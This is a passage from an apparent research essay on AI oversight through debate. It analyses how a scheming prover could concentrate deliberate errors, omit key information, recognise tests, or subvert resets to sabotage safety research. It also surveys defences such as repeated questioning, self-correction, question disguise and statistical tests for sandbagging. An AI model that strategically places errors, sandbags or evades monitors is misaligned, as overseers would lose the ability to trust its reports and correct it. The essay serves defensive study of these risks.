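| 5 | about 5 | 40 |
| 10 | about 0.004 | 20 |

Raising Z from 5 to 10 almost eliminates the danger from independent errors but only halves the danger from deliberate ones. Shortening the runs also helps mainly against independent errors. If the same 20,000 actions are split into 400 runs of 50, there is only about a 6% chance that independent errors reach five in at least one run, but a prover that chooses where to make its errors can still reach five in 40 runs.

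If an average error rate is all that the overseer can guarantee, the general limit is

share of runs with Z or more errors ≤ nε/Z

because each such run uses up at least Z errors. In the example, this comes to 2/5, and a prover that places its errors can reach the limit exactly. To keep the share below one run in 1,000, the error rate would have to be no more than one action in 40,000. If the errors were independent, about one in 270 would do. Knowing that errors are independent therefore lets the overseer accept a prover that errs about 150 times as often.

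In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about what each error does, but an expected number of bad actions per run does not account for the worst possible placement of those errors. UK AISI acknowledges this difficulty in its 2025 research agenda. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data, but in the worst case for safety, the model controls them strategically.

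Resetting the datacentre does not stop a prover from concentrating its errors in certain projects. Each copy of the agent could follow the same rule, such as making five errors in any project on security and none in other projects. If 40 of the 100 projects concern security, the copies will produce the pattern in the example without communicating.

A limit on the error rate within each run would solve the problem. If no run can have an error rate above 1%, each can contain at most two bad actions, so the agent cannot reach five however it arranges them. But the theorems on debate bound the error rate only on average over many questions. Retraining does not provide a limit within each run if the agent can make five errors before the next update, and the developers cannot train away an error that debate has failed to catch.

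### Showing that errors are independent

Without a limit on errors in each run, the overseer has to show that the errors are independent, and even an honest prover's errors often are not. Suppose every error is an accident, but one run in ten is on a hard project, where the prover gets 5.5% of its actions wrong instead of the usual 0.5%. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 10 runs in 100 contain five or more errors, twice as many as an overseer who assumed independence would expect.

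Errors can also lead to more errors within a run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in one at a time. The researchers then altered the record of the models' earlier answers to include more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models' later answers were, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected, so the effect may matter less for the systems that developers would now use as provers.

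A single mistake can still spoil a whole run if nobody corrects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which the original fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and because the sample contains only failures, we can't tell from it how often agents recover. When ten later actions follow from one wrong belief, an overseer has to decide whether to count one error or eleven, and the choice affects both ε and Z.

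Separate runs may not be independent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI researchers with shared weights and training data will tend to share errors, even if none of them is scheming. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but may all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if the papers are wrong exactly when the shared theory is false.

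To find out how the error rate changes during a task, the overseer needs repeated runs of the same task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why success rates on different tasks are not enough. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate throughout each task, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. Runs on the difficult tasks tend to fail early, so the runs still going are mostly on easy ones. The failure rate then appears to fall over time, although it does not change within any task. Repeating one task shows whether the rate changes within that task, but only under test conditions. A prover that recognised the test could spread its errors evenly during it and bunch them afterwards.

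### How the count can go wrong

Even a reliable count of errors may not be enough. Buhl and colleagues list several ways their fourth claim could fail, which they call defeaters. One is that bad actions could accumulate across runs. In the example, the agent makes five errors in every 500 actions on average, so sabotage that needs five could succeed within about three runs if its effects carried over. The resets are meant to prevent this, but the agent might interfere with them, or its copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model.

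Retraining may also make the agent more capable, which can lower Z. If the agent learned to sabotage a run with two bad actions instead of five, it could use the same 200 errors to sabotage all 100 runs. Developers would therefore have to assess Z before deployment and again as the agent improved.

The whole procedure could also break down if the developers don't stick to it or the agent disables the retraining. In the comments on UK AISI's online version of the sketch, a reader predicted that the AI systems would subvert the set-up, for instance by persuading a human to let them out. One of the researchers replied that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the argument and that they had not emphasised this defeater enough.

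Some harmful outputs would not count as errors at all, because they mislead without being false. Christiano had already warned that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand, even when every decision is low-stakes. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal from UK AISI, describes an agent that gives sound advice on which experiments to run first but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. Its error rate could be zero. (A commenter objected that this would be ordinary sandbagging if people could recognise the omission once someone pointed it out, because training could then reward the fuller answer.)

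The proposed remedy is a training game meant to make the agent's choices among equally good answers independent, rather than to test whether they are. An opponent secretly picks a test for suspicious answers. If the agent's answer fails, the opponent wins by producing a similarly good answer that passes. An agent that always favours the same hidden aim is easy to beat, so the agent has to vary its choices.

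The theoretical result guarantees only that at least half of the agent's answers are harmless, assuming that every harmful answer has a harmless one of similar quality close to it. One critic argued that the opponent could also pick tests that flag harmless answers, which would push a well-behaved agent towards harmful ones. A defender of the proposal thought this would have little effect in practice. He also argued that the game could be useful without removing every harmful answer, as long as it stopped the agent from serving the same hidden aim in answer after answer.

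### When one error is enough

Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument does not work where a few errors can cause serious harm. In that case the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third also fails because retraining may come too late. They doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will ever be in a low-stakes setting. They think earlier, carefully confined systems might be, and that these could do essential safety research.

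If one bad action can cause a catastrophe, treating every error as the worst possible one rules out almost any deployment. At an error rate of 1% per action, about 87% of 200-action runs would contain at least one error if errors were independent. This treatment is much too pessimistic for an honest prover, because most accidental errors are not catastrophic. Suppose only one in 1,000 would be. Then 200 accidental errors carry about an 18% chance of catastrophe, while a saboteur can choose the catastrophic error at its first opportunity. To use such a system, an overseer therefore needs evidence about why it makes errors.

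Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, although they expect this to only partly repair the fourth claim. They also hope that the errors that survive debate training will be less severe, because people may be less likely to misjudge serious matters. They say they are far from confident in these ideas.

Later work by Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the safety case, gives some reason to doubt that hope. They argue that training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Such errors can still be serious. In one of their examples, an AI researcher runs a test for scheming with a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily overlook the name, but it could invalidate the result. A prover that chooses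 its errors would look for ones that are both serious and easy to miss.

### When the cause of an error matters

An overseer can ignore the cause of errors when each one does limited damage and the losses add up, as with the refunds. When harm requires several errors together, the overseer can ignore the cause only if the prover could not reach Z even by bunching all its errors as tightly as possible. In the example with Z = 5, a proven limit of four errors per run would be enough, provided that errors in different runs cannot combine. If they can, the agent would have to make fewer than five errors in all 20,000 actions, a rate below one in 4,000.

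Whether errors are random or deliberate matters if the deployment is safe only when errors are spread out, or if a single error could be catastrophic. If a prover can do harm with true statements, the overseer has to check for more than errors.

The limit ε′ holds only for debaters that did not deliberately underperform in training, so an overseer has to rule this out even if they can ignore the cause of errors during deployment.

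## Repeating and randomising questions

An overseer can try to stop the prover from choosing which questions it gets wrong, either by asking each question many times or by disguising it so that the prover cannot tell which question it is helping to answer. Some mathematical questions can be disguised completely, in which case the overseer does not need to know whether an error was deliberate, but questions in ordinary language can only be partly disguised.

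### Asking the same question again

Suppose a prover answers yes-or-no questions and gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently on every attempt. The overseer asks each question 11 times and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least six of the 11 answers are wrong:

Pr(majority wrong) = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k) ≈ 0.0003

If a prover has an independent 10% chance of error each time it answers a question, the majority of 11 answers is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if the prover always fails on a chosen 10% of questions and always answers the others correctly, its 11 answers to each question agree, and the majority is still wrong on 10% of questions.

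Most provers will make both random and fixed errors. If a prover always gets 2% of questions wrong and random slips bring the total to 10%, a majority vote over 11 attempts cuts the error rate to just over 2%. The vote removes nearly all the slips but leaves the fixed errors, including any the prover chose to make. A deliberate error can survive the vote even if the prover doesn't make it every time. If it answers a chosen question wrongly in 60% of attempts, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time.

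Voting helps honest models when their samples go wrong in different ways. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. On harder material, errors can be correlated strongly enough that voting lowers accuracy. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), the majority of three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4, while an ordinary single call scored 78.5. When Gemini misread a scene, it tended to make the same mistake in at least two of the three runs. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems it studied.

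Reasoning models make fewer errors, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that their errors cluster more on the same wrong answer. It found only suggestive evidence that this clustering makes voting less useful. The paper also tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

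An overseer might instead poll different models, hoping that they don't share the prover's aims, but they may still share its misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right.

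### Self-correction

The overseer can ask random questions whose answers together determine the answer to the original question, instead of repeating that question. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) developed this idea for computer programs that give wrong answers on some inputs.

The simplest case is a linear function, one for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Here the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, and addition wraps round at n as it does on a clock. To find f(x), the overseer does the following:

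1. Pick a number r at random, with every value equally likely.
2. Ask one copy of the prover for f(x + r) and a separate copy for f(r).
3. Subtract the second answer from the first.
4. Repeat with a fresh r each time and take the most common result.

For example, if f(x) = 7x and n = 101, then f(20) is 140 − 101 = 39. Suppose the overseer wants this value and r is 95, so x + r wraps round to 14. One copy receives 14 and the other receives 95, so neither receives 20. They return f(14) = 98 and f(95) = 59, and the difference is 39.

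Now let the prover be wrong on any 5% of inputs it likes. Since r is random, the answer for r is wrong with probability 5%. For a fixed x, each possible value of x + r comes from exactly one value of r, so x + r is also equally likely to be any input, and its answer is wrong with probability 5% too. The subtraction can go wrong only if at least one of the two answers is wrong, so for every x,

Pr(one draw gives the wrong f(x)) ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

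The draws are independent, so the majority of 11 is wrong at most about 0.03% of the time, as with random errors. A prover that wants the overseer to get f(20) wrong gains nothing by failing on 20, because the overseer asks about 20 only by chance. To succeed, it would have to fail on a large share of all inputs. If its error rate is below one quarter, each draw is right more than half the time, and enough repetitions will give the correct answer.

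The overseer can check that the error rate is low without knowing any of the right answers in advance. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the two tests that Rubinfeld and colleagues used. The first checks that the prover's answers satisfy f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for random a and b. A prover that consistently computed 8x instead of 7x would pass, so the second checks that adding 1 to the input adds 7 to the answer. For multiplication with remainders, the combined test almost always passes a program wrong on at most one input in 864 and almost always fails one wrong on at least one in 16.

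The method needs an algebraic structure that lets the overseer recover the answer for the real input, x, from answers to random questions. Each answer must also be independent of the other questions. A copy of the prover that saw both x + r and r could subtract them to find x, then answer wrongly only when x was its target, so the overseer has to use separate copies that cannot communicate. Each copy then sees one uniformly random input, whether the overseer is testing it or using its answer, so it can't infer x or tell which case it is in. If the overseer mixes tests with real questions, the prover can't behave well only during the tests.

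Warmbrand lists other functions that allow self-correction, including multiplication of whole numbers, matrices and polynomials. Some need more questions per draw, which reduces the error rate the method can tolerate. To multiply two whole numbers, the overseer splits each into two random parts and asks for four products. If the prover gets one product in 16 wrong, a draw is right at least three quarters of the time. The standard method for a polynomial of degree d asks d + 1 questions, so degree 20 takes 21. If the prover is wrong on 5% of inputs, the chances of error for those 21 questions add up to 105%, so this simple bound doesn't guarantee that a draw is ever right.

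A function for which this works is called random self-reducible, meaning that its value at any input is easy to compute from its values at a few inputs that are each random on their own. *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik, 1994) reports that every self-corrector then known relied on some form of this property, and that it was an open question whether all self-correctors must. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes software that searches for new self-reductions by sampling a program at random inputs, fitting algebraic relationships to the results and formally verifying them. One version uses a language model to suggest which inputs to query. Such software could extend the method to more mathematical functions, but most questions an overseer wants to ask an AI researcher do not have this structure.

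### Trained models and approximate answers

Trained models usually give approximate answers to noisy questions. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapted self-correction to such models to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted by an attacker. In the paper's example, a tax authority buys a model that detects fraud with 90% accuracy, but the supplier has secretly arranged for it to clear anyone on a list of favoured people. The authority might be able to remove the backdoor's effect even though the backdoor may be impossible to detect.

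The method for linear functions must change when inputs are real measurements within a limited range. If x is close to the edge of the range, x + r may fall outside it, where there is no reason to expect the model to be accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points that lie on a straight line with x, so that each point on its own is uniformly random within the range. They query the model at both points, extend the line through the two answers to x, and take the median over many repetitions.

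Extending the line magnifies small errors. When each input has n measurements, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ only if the model is within δ/(20n) on most inputs and the true answers are about that close to a linear function. For a tax bill that depends on 100 numbers, a guarantee of £20 requires the model to be within a penny on most returns. The attacker can still choose the error within that £20. A refined version removes any systematic push in one direction if the noise in the true answers is benign.

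The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's motives. The defender can measure the model's average accuracy on random samples, and the only security assumption concerns the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control. The guarantee therefore applies to a prover that sandbags on selected inputs just as it does to a backdoored model. But it holds only where the true answers have a known and simple form, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

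### How much chosen errors cost

Coding theory measures the difference between random and chosen errors precisely. A sender encodes a message as a longer string of bits, so that the receiver can recover it even if the channel flips some of them. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the largest share of the transmitted bits that can carry information is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

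The share of bits that can carry information is about one half when 11% of the bits flip at random and about 19% when a quarter do. It stays above zero at any flip rate below one half. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, contrast this with a channel where an adversary chooses which bits to flip. If the receiver has to recover a single message, the share falls to zero once the adversary can flip a quarter of the bits.

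The limit is one quarter because any code that carries information at a steady rate has two codewords that differ in at most about half their positions. An adversary can flip half of those differing positions, a quarter of all the bits, and leave the received string exactly halfway between the two codewords. Random flips at the same rate would be spread over the whole string, so the received string would differ from the original in about a quarter of its positions and from the other codeword in about half.

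Self-correction has the same limit. Two different linear functions with yes-or-no values disagree on half of all inputs. A prover that is wrong on a quarter of inputs could therefore be equally close to both functions, and no series of questions would show which one it was meant to compute.

### Scrambling with a secret

A sender and receiver who share a secret can do much better. Lipton (2009), in *Worst Case Complexity*, describes his own method for making chosen errors behave like random ones. The sender encodes the message with a code designed for random noise, shuffles the bits, and flips a random selection of them. The receiver knows the shuffle and the flips and reverses both. In symbols, if X is the encoded message, π the shuffle, R the random flips and N the errors that the channel adds, the channel receives π(X) ⊕ R and the receiver recovers

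X ⊕ π⁻¹(N),

where ⊕ means flipping the bits that the second string marks. The channel may have flipped 100 bits in a row, but after the receiver reverses the shuffle, those errors fall at random places in the message. The random flips matter because they make the transmitted bits look like noise, so the channel can't work out the shuffle from their pattern. Any code that copes with a given rate of random errors then copes with the same rate of chosen ones.

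Lipton limited the channel to feasible computation so that a short secret could generate all the randomness needed. Micali, Peikert and colleagues point out in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* that with a long enough secret, the method works even against a channel with unlimited computing power. This matters for oversight because the prover is more capable than the overseer. They also warn that each part of the secret is safe to use only once, since an adversary that sees it reused may learn how the scrambling works. In *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors*, Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2026) constructed secret-key codes that match Lipton's efficiency and stay secure even when the adversary can repeatedly request encodings and decodings.

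Communication engineers would prefer to avoid shared secrets, because the two parties have to agree on them beforehand. In *Strong Codes For Weak Channels* (2010), Lipton praised Guruswami and Smith for removing that requirement for some limited channels. An overseer both asks the question and reads the answer, so it doesn't have to agree on a secret with anyone and only has to keep it from the prover.

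Questions are harder to scramble than bits sent over a channel, because a prover has to interpret a question to answer it, while a channel only has to carry the bits. Linear functions avoid this problem. If r is a secret random number, x + r looks random to the prover, but the prover can still compute f(x + r). Nobody knows how to scramble the question "Does this program contain a security hole?" that thoroughly and still get a useful answer.

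### What works in ordinary language

An overseer can reword a question, reorder its parts, give it to a fresh copy of the model, or hide it among others. Each measure removes some of the cues that a prover could use to decide where to fail.

Rewording works against failures that depend on wording. In another version of the tax example, the supplier can get a fraudulent return cleared by making a small change to the address, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street". Rewriting every address in a standard form would remove that signal, but it would not affect the list of favoured people, because the taxpayer is the same however the return is worded. Likewise, a prover that deliberately misses security holes in monitoring software can recognise such software in any paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

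Goldwasser and colleagues explain this weakness mathematically for randomised smoothing, which queries a model at many points close to x and combines the answers. Smoothing helps against small disturbances, but an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x while barely reducing the model's overall accuracy. Self-correction avoids this by spreading its queries over the whole range of inputs. Paraphrases stay close to the original in meaning, so they resemble smoothing much more than self-correction. They may not reduce honest errors much either. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work arguing that adding variety through perturbations doesn't raise the ceiling on majority-voting accuracy, because the errors remain equally correlated.

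Reordering prevents a prover from choosing its failures by position, for example by reviewing the first 150 functions carefully and neglecting the rest. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that shuffling answer options can also expose position habits in models told to sandbag. Fresh copies can't see how many errors earlier copies made, so they can't use that record to plan around the error allowance. They also avoid the loss of accuracy that Sinha and colleagues observed when a model's record contained its own earlier mistakes. But fresh copies can still follow a shared rule without communicating, which also weakens the protection gained by requiring a paper to pass several debates, as in Buhl and colleagues' safety case.

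Hiding which questions matter comes closest to scrambling. In the earlier example, a prover that chose where to place its errors could sabotage 40 of 100 research runs, while independent errors would reach the same threshold in only about five. A prover that couldn't tell which run an action belonged to could do no better than independent errors. For a list of separate checks, such as whether each of 10,000 files has the right permissions, an overseer could hide the project each check belongs to by removing names and mixing the projects together. This is much harder for research, because the prover needs to know an experiment's purpose to design it well, and that purpose reveals the project. Removing context also makes an honest prover less accurate, so the overseer would have to allow it more errors.

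Disguising the important questions can limit the damage considerably, even if the disguise is imperfect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions matter and the prover can make 50 errors without raising suspicion. If it recognises the important questions perfectly, it can fail on all 50. If it correctly flags 80% of the important questions but wrongly flags 20% of the others, it will flag 230 questions, of which 40 matter. Spreading 50 errors at random over those 230 would make it fail on about nine important questions, compared with two or three if it couldn't recognise them at all. A prover that knew which of its guesses were most reliable would do better than nine, so the overseer needs to know both how often the prover guesses right and how well it can rank questions by their likelihood of being important.

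Current models internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe ranked a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. This doesn't show that the models act on the distinction. If a prover does act on it, hiding a few test questions among real ones won't work unless the test questions look real.

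*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes one way to make test prompts look real. Test prompts tend to be longer and more structured than those from users, so a language model rewrites each one in seven versions that read like normal requests but keep the same meaning and risk. A probe then picks the version that looks most like deployment. A prover might still recognise a test from cues that the probe doesn't measure, including the subject of the question, which the rewriting deliberately preserves.

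*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, had a small effect on how well 35 open models could tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the largest fall was about 0.10, and only four models' scores fell by more than 0.05. These were small models, and the rewrite changed only one source of cues. The experiments on rewriting also measure whether models recognise a test, which is easier to study than whether a prover would use that knowledge to choose when to fail.

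An overseer could randomise the answers instead. UK AISI considers requiring each answer to have a particular hash, a short code computed from the text that changes unpredictably whenever the text does. This would rule out most answers at random, including most of those a prover might prefer for its own reasons. But a prover could keep the content it wanted and adjust the wording until the hash matched. To prevent this, the restriction would have to apply to the substance of an answer, and nobody has a reliable way to separate that from its wording. A prover could also underperform so that the overseer restricts its choices too little.

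### When the judge makes systematic errors

The judge's errors raise the same problem. Polling more people removes random mistakes but not a bias that most people share. UK AISI notes that such biases tend to be highly correlated across judges and over time. A dishonest prover can then steer the debate towards questions that people already get wrong.

One proposed remedy assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which. The critic may replace the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction with its own. If prover and critic both have unlimited ability, the prover can win only with an argument that would still hold under any such set of errors. A claim with many separate lines of support could therefore succeed, but a claim that rests on one human judgement would fail because the critic could overrule that judgement.

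The critic can't write out its choice for every possible question, so the protocol saves a copy of the critic before the debate begins. Whenever the debate needs a human judgement, the overseer asks the saved copy whether it would overrule that judgement, then resets the copy so that it can't adapt its choices to earlier questions. The overseer also asks the copy a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many judgements.

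The sample has to come from a particular mix of questions, and debate may produce a very different mix. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while a trained prover picks almost all its questions from that 1%. Self-correction solves this problem for linear functions by making every question uniformly random, but this doesn't work in debate because the questions have to follow from the argument.

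The remedy can also give the critic too much power. All the human judgements relevant to a claim may make up far less than 1% of possible questions, so a critic that chooses its set after seeing the claim could overrule every one of them and defeat a true claim. Conversely, a critic could deliberately let a false claim pass by overruling nothing.

Setting ε is also difficult, because many of the overseer's questions have no independent answer to check human judgement against. Where more time and expertise produce better answers, the overseer could use those to estimate the error rate. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. That would find the largest error allowance at which the protocol is still useful, but this might be smaller than the judges' true error rate.

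## Statistical tests on a record of errors

An overseer who can't stop a prover from recognising the important questions can still check afterwards whether it treated them differently. This requires a log of past answers that records, for each question, the right answer and details such as topic, length and how serious a mistake would have been. The right answers have to come from an independent check, such as an expert review of a random sample. If the overseer relied on the judge's verdicts instead, any error that fooled the judge would be logged as correct.

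### A null model of honest error

A statistical test needs a null hypothesis, which describes what the log would look like if nothing unusual were going on. Here it is that the prover's errors are random, with a chance that depends only on difficulty. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, turns this into a formula. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

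Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If a = 1 and the ability is two units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%.

The overseer should estimate a and b from the answers of other models that it trusts. If the prover's own answers were included, the questions it failed on purpose would look harder than they are, and its failures on them would look like ordinary errors. With these estimates fixed, the overseer estimates the prover's ability from its whole record and checks whether the pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible for a model of that ability.

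Suppose the formula gives the prover a 90% chance of answering each of five easy questions correctly and a 30% chance for each of five hard ones. Getting all the easy questions and one hard one right is an ordinary result. Getting three easy and three hard ones right gives the same total score, but that pattern is 441 times less likely, because each of the two exchanges of an easy success for a hard one makes it 21 times less likely. Person-fit statistics measure how unusual the pattern of right and wrong answers is across a whole test.

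In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a person-fit statistic on models they had told to exaggerate their caution in a safety test. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. The statistic flagged 90% of runs in which the models changed their behaviour only on one category of question, and 97% of runs in which they changed it only after a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of runs in which they changed it on every question, because such a model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest, and the two checks together found at least 94% of runs of each kind.

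These results come from about 30 runs of each kind, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade the checks. A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high if sandbagging is rare. If ten of 1,000 models sandbag selectively and the check catches nine of them, it also flags 99 of the 990 honest models, so about 8% of the flagged models are sandbagging.

Estimating difficulty is hard when few trusted models are available. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used six small models, each at two settings. They could fit a difficulty for only 339 of 492 reasoning questions and 249 of 495 mathematics questions, because questions that all or none of the models solve give no usable estimate. In a simulation with a similar number of models, the fitted difficulties put questions in nearly the right order, but the estimates of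 discrimination were much less reliable. The problem is worse when the prover is stronger than every trusted model, because the overseer can't tell from the log how hard the prover should find questions that no trusted model can solve. These are often the questions the overseer most needs help with.

The formula also assumes that once ability and difficulty are known, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested this by running small models through the same questions 30 to 100 times. In 12 experiments where each answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices), Ali found no sign that answers to different questions were right or wrong together. Groups of answers were right or wrong together when they shared a seed or a set of worked examples. An overseer who sees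 clustered errors should therefore rule out such causes before suspecting the prover.

Ali's test could miss a small set of coordinated errors. In simulations, it detected a cluster of nine linked questions at most a quarter of the time. It also leaves out questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so a prover that failed the same chosen questions every time would pass.

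### Scores below chance

One test needs no estimate of difficulty. Forensic neuropsychologists use it on people who may be faking memory loss. The person answers a series of two-choice questions about an event. Someone who remembers nothing has to guess and will get about half of them right. To score well below half, a person has to know the right answers and avoid them. A clinical review, *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, treats a score significantly below chance as the defining sign of faking, but describes the meaning of low scores that are still far above chance as unsettled.

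On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 25 right on average. The probability of 15 or fewer is

Pr(X ≤ 15) = Σ (k = 0 to 15) C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100−k) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. A prover that scores 15 is therefore probably using what it knows to avoid the right answers. But a prover that could get 90 right can drop to 60 or even 25 without failing this test.

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that forced choice tests catch 40–60% of people who fake an impairment in laboratory studies and clear about 95% of genuine cases. Nearly half of fakers deliberately mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. Orthey and colleagues looked for other signs of faking in 73 people who did this while pretending to be red-green colour-blind. In each of 100 trials, each participant had to pick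 the green square from a red and a green one.

People who try to look random tend to switch between right and wrong answers too often. In one version of a colour-blindness test, counting these switches did better than chance at separating people faking the condition from simulated colour-blind people, but it did not do so reliably in the other version. In that second version, the colours varied in strength, which makes no difference to someone who can't tell them apart. This variation had a statistically significant effect on the answers of 28% of the fakers, compared with 5% of the simulated colour-blind people. An overseer could similarly label randomly chosen questions "advanced". A prover that fails more often on the labelled questions might be imitating how it thinks a weaker model would behave, although an honest model might also respond to the label.

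The below-chance test can give false alarms if the overseer gets the chance level wrong. Suppose 40% of the right answers in a test are C and only 10% are A. A model that always answers A scores 10% without knowing anything. Gan and colleagues therefore compare the score with the share of the rarest correct letter. If p is how often each letter is correct and q is how often the model chooses it, a model whose choices are unrelated to the right answers has an expected score of

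Σ p × q ≥ the smallest p.

A score significantly below that minimum shows that the model's answers are related to the right ones, but not why. The model may have followed an instruction to answer wrongly. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, notes that a systematic technical error can also produce such low scores. With AI models, a misaligned answer key could cause them.

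### Two studies of small models

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried the clinical test on three small language models told to underperform: Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics), so pure guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that level. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama in law.

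Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to do badly and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it by favouring certain positions in the list of options. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%, whereas its honest answers were spread almost evenly. As a result, its accuracy on physics questions whose right answer was E rose by 33 percentage points under the instruction.

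Some of the models could avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to choose the least likely option, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%. Each of these results comes from only about 167 questions, which is enough to show that the lowest scores are below chance, but not some of the higher ones, such as Phi's 8.4% in law. Llama did not fall below chance even with this instruction.

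Cacioli's second study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave the same models the same 2,000 questions with the options rotated, to check whether Llama was choosing answers by position or by content. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. It scored 72.1% when the right answer was at E, compared with 38.0% overall when it was trying its best. When the right answer was at A, it scored 4.3%. An overseer who looked only at the questions with the right answer at A could conclude that Llama was deliberately avoiding the right answer, when it in fact preferred E and F.

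The position effect is clear for Llama across the questions as a whole, but not on each question. Cacioli decided in advance to call the behaviour position-following if Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. The effect also changed in strength between the studies, from 31.8% on E to 51.2%, although the model, the questions and their order were the same. Phi favoured option J in the first study but not in the second.

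Newer and larger models can behave differently. Gan and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to aim for various fractions of their normal score on 250 four-option questions. At a target of 60%, Claude still scored 98%. At targets of 20% for Claude and 30% for Gemini, both scored 1.2%, or three right answers. The rarest correct letter made up 23.7% of the answer key, so this is very strong evidence that the models knew which answers to avoid. But under a different instruction, GPT-5.6 fell to 32% and spread its answers fairly evenly over the four letters, which the below-chance test would not catch.

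### Regularities in the wrong answers

A model can strongly prefer one letter without failing deliberately. Ali found that Llama-3.2-1B, an even smaller model, answered A 81% of the time while answering normally. Rotating the options removes much of the confusion. Suppose each question appears four times, with the right answer at a different letter each time, and counts as correct only if the model is right every time. A guesser with any fixed letter preference then has at most a 1 in 256 chance of getting credit for a question. To test for sandbagging, the overseer should compare the prover's letter preference with its preference when it has no apparent reason to fail.

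The choice of wrong answers can also help reveal sandbagging, because honest models often make the same mistake. Suppose an honest prover's errors would match the usual wrong answer 87% of the time, the rate of agreement in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. If it has made 20 errors, the chance that ten or fewer match is less than one in 10,000. A prover that deliberately picked among three wrong options at random would match only about seven times, so this test could detect it.

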